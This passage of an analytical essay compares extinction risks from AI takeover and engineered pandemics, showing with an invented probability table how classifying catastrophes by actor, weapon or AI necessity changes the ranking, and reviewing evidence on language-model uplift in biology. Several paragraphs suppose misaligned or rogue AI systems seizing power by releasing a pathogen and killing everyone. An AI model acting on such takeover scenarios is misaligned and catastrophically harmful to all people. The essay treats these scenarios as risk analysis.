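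The warning has probably made the first of them smaller. The synthetic biologist John Glass said nearly everyone agrees that *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, which Ireland (2026) took as his title. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. But Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think, and RAND says some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. A voluntary consensus among scientists also does not stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

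Ord's estimate and the tournament's both predate the 2024 warning. Some of the biorisk experts may already have had something like mirror bacteria in mind, but the rest might now give a higher figure. If that figure were 2%, the break-even for takeover would be 8% instead of 4%, and Carlsmith's 5% would no longer put AI first.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible route to extinction from pathogens may combine one or more of them with other causes. A pandemic might kill most people and leave the rest too weak to survive a second disaster. One could attribute such an extinction to either disaster or both, so the ranking also depends on that choice.

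### Classifying a pandemic by cause or by weapon

An AI might try to seize power by releasing a pathogen. Greenblatt suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. Such a pandemic counts as an AI catastrophe if we classify by who is acting, but as an engineered pandemic, like one released by a cult, if we classify by weapon.

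The invented numbers below divide a 3% chance of extinction this century into four cases. The last three columns show where each case falls under each rule.

| How everyone dies | Probability | By who is acting | By weapon | By whether AI was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over and kills everyone without a pathogen | 1.0% | AI | AI | AI |
| An AI takes over by releasing a pathogen | 0.8% | AI | Pandemic | AI |
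| A person releases a pathogen they could not have made without AI | 0.5% | Pandemic | Pandemic | AI |
| A person releases a pathogen made without AI | 0.7% | Pandemic | Pandemic | Pandemic |
| **Total for AI** | | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| **Total for pandemics** | | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

If catastrophes are classified by who is acting, AI catastrophes are 1.5 times as likely as pandemics. If they are classified by the weapon used, pandemics are twice as likely as AI catastrophes. If any catastrophe that required AI counts as an AI catastrophe, AI leads by more than three to one. All three rankings use the same forecast and the same definition of extinction, and differ only in how they classify catastrophes.

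A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines, or whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA, should total the risk by weapon, because those measures might help whether a person or an AI is responsible for the attack. A company deciding whether its AI systems are safe to release has more reason to count every catastrophe that would not have happened without them.

The tournament's questions did not settle which rule to use, and participants seem to have followed different ones. Hadshar quotes a team saying that many forecasters thought AI could cause a catastrophe through a "super pathogen" that it developed or released, by accident or on purpose. Those forecasters presumably counted the deaths under AI, whereas the biorisk experts, if Williams's suggestion is right, counted them under pathogens.

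The separate questions about biological attacks covered only attacks by states and "non-state actors", defined as individuals, groups and organisations without official ties to a government. It is unclear whether that definition includes an AI. An expert worried about AI-released pathogens might therefore have included them in the overall estimate of extinction but not in the answers about attacks.

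If that happened, the AI experts' 3% for extinction and the biorisk experts' 1% could count the same deaths. Suppose half of the 1% was about AI. Classifying catastrophes by who is acting would lower engineered pandemics to 0.5%, and takeover would then need a probability of only 2% to rank first. Classifying them by weapon would leave pathogens with the whole 1% and reduce the AI experts' 3% by an unknown amount.

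ÓhÉigeartaigh's review classifies some of these cases differently again, listing AI's acceleration of other sciences, including bioscience, as one of three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. A reader who adds his AI pathways to his biological threats could count an AI-enabled pandemic twice.

Classifying catastrophes by who causes them also leaves some hard cases. A misaligned AI might release a pathogen that kills everyone, then stop working a few weeks later because nobody is left to run the power stations. It would have caused human extinction without taking over or leaving an AI civilisation behind. This catastrophe would belong under "AI" but not under "AI takeover".

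### Evidence that AI helps people make pathogens

The third row of the table depends on how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Much of the worry comes from language models that answer expert questions about biology well. A sceptical team in the tournament pointed out that creating a new pathogen would also take many laboratory experiments, and that intelligence can't replace them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, either with help from language models or with only the internet. In total, 5.2% of the language-model group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

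This is much better evidence than a quiz because people had to do hands-on work. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists. But only about four people succeeded with language models and five without. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, so that ten people succeeded with them, a trial of this size would probably not have found a significant difference. The group with models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

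The trial also can't show what newer models do or how much they help people with laboratory experience. Developers address some of this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

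The card and the trial are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with older models, while Anthropic judged what a newer one could do for capable groups. A system card is more up to date than a trial can be, but it is a company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The quoted judgement also describes the model without safeguards, whereas most people would use it with them. No randomised trial with 2026 models has yet shown whether novices now do better in the laboratory.

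Neither source measures anything close to the probability of extinction. A person who gets real help from AI could still produce a pathogen that kills only thousands of people, or nobody. One tournament team expected AI to make countermeasures easier too, though producing vaccines and antidotes at scale would still take time.

If AI turns out to help people a lot in making pathogens, AI takeover could lose first place. In the table, pandemics caused by people are at 1.2%, and those caused by AI systems count toward AI's 1.8%. Suppose the chance that a person uses AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone rose from 0.5% to 1.2% because models improved. Engineered pandemics would then be at 1.9%, ahead of AI's 1.8%, if catastrophes are classified by who is acting.
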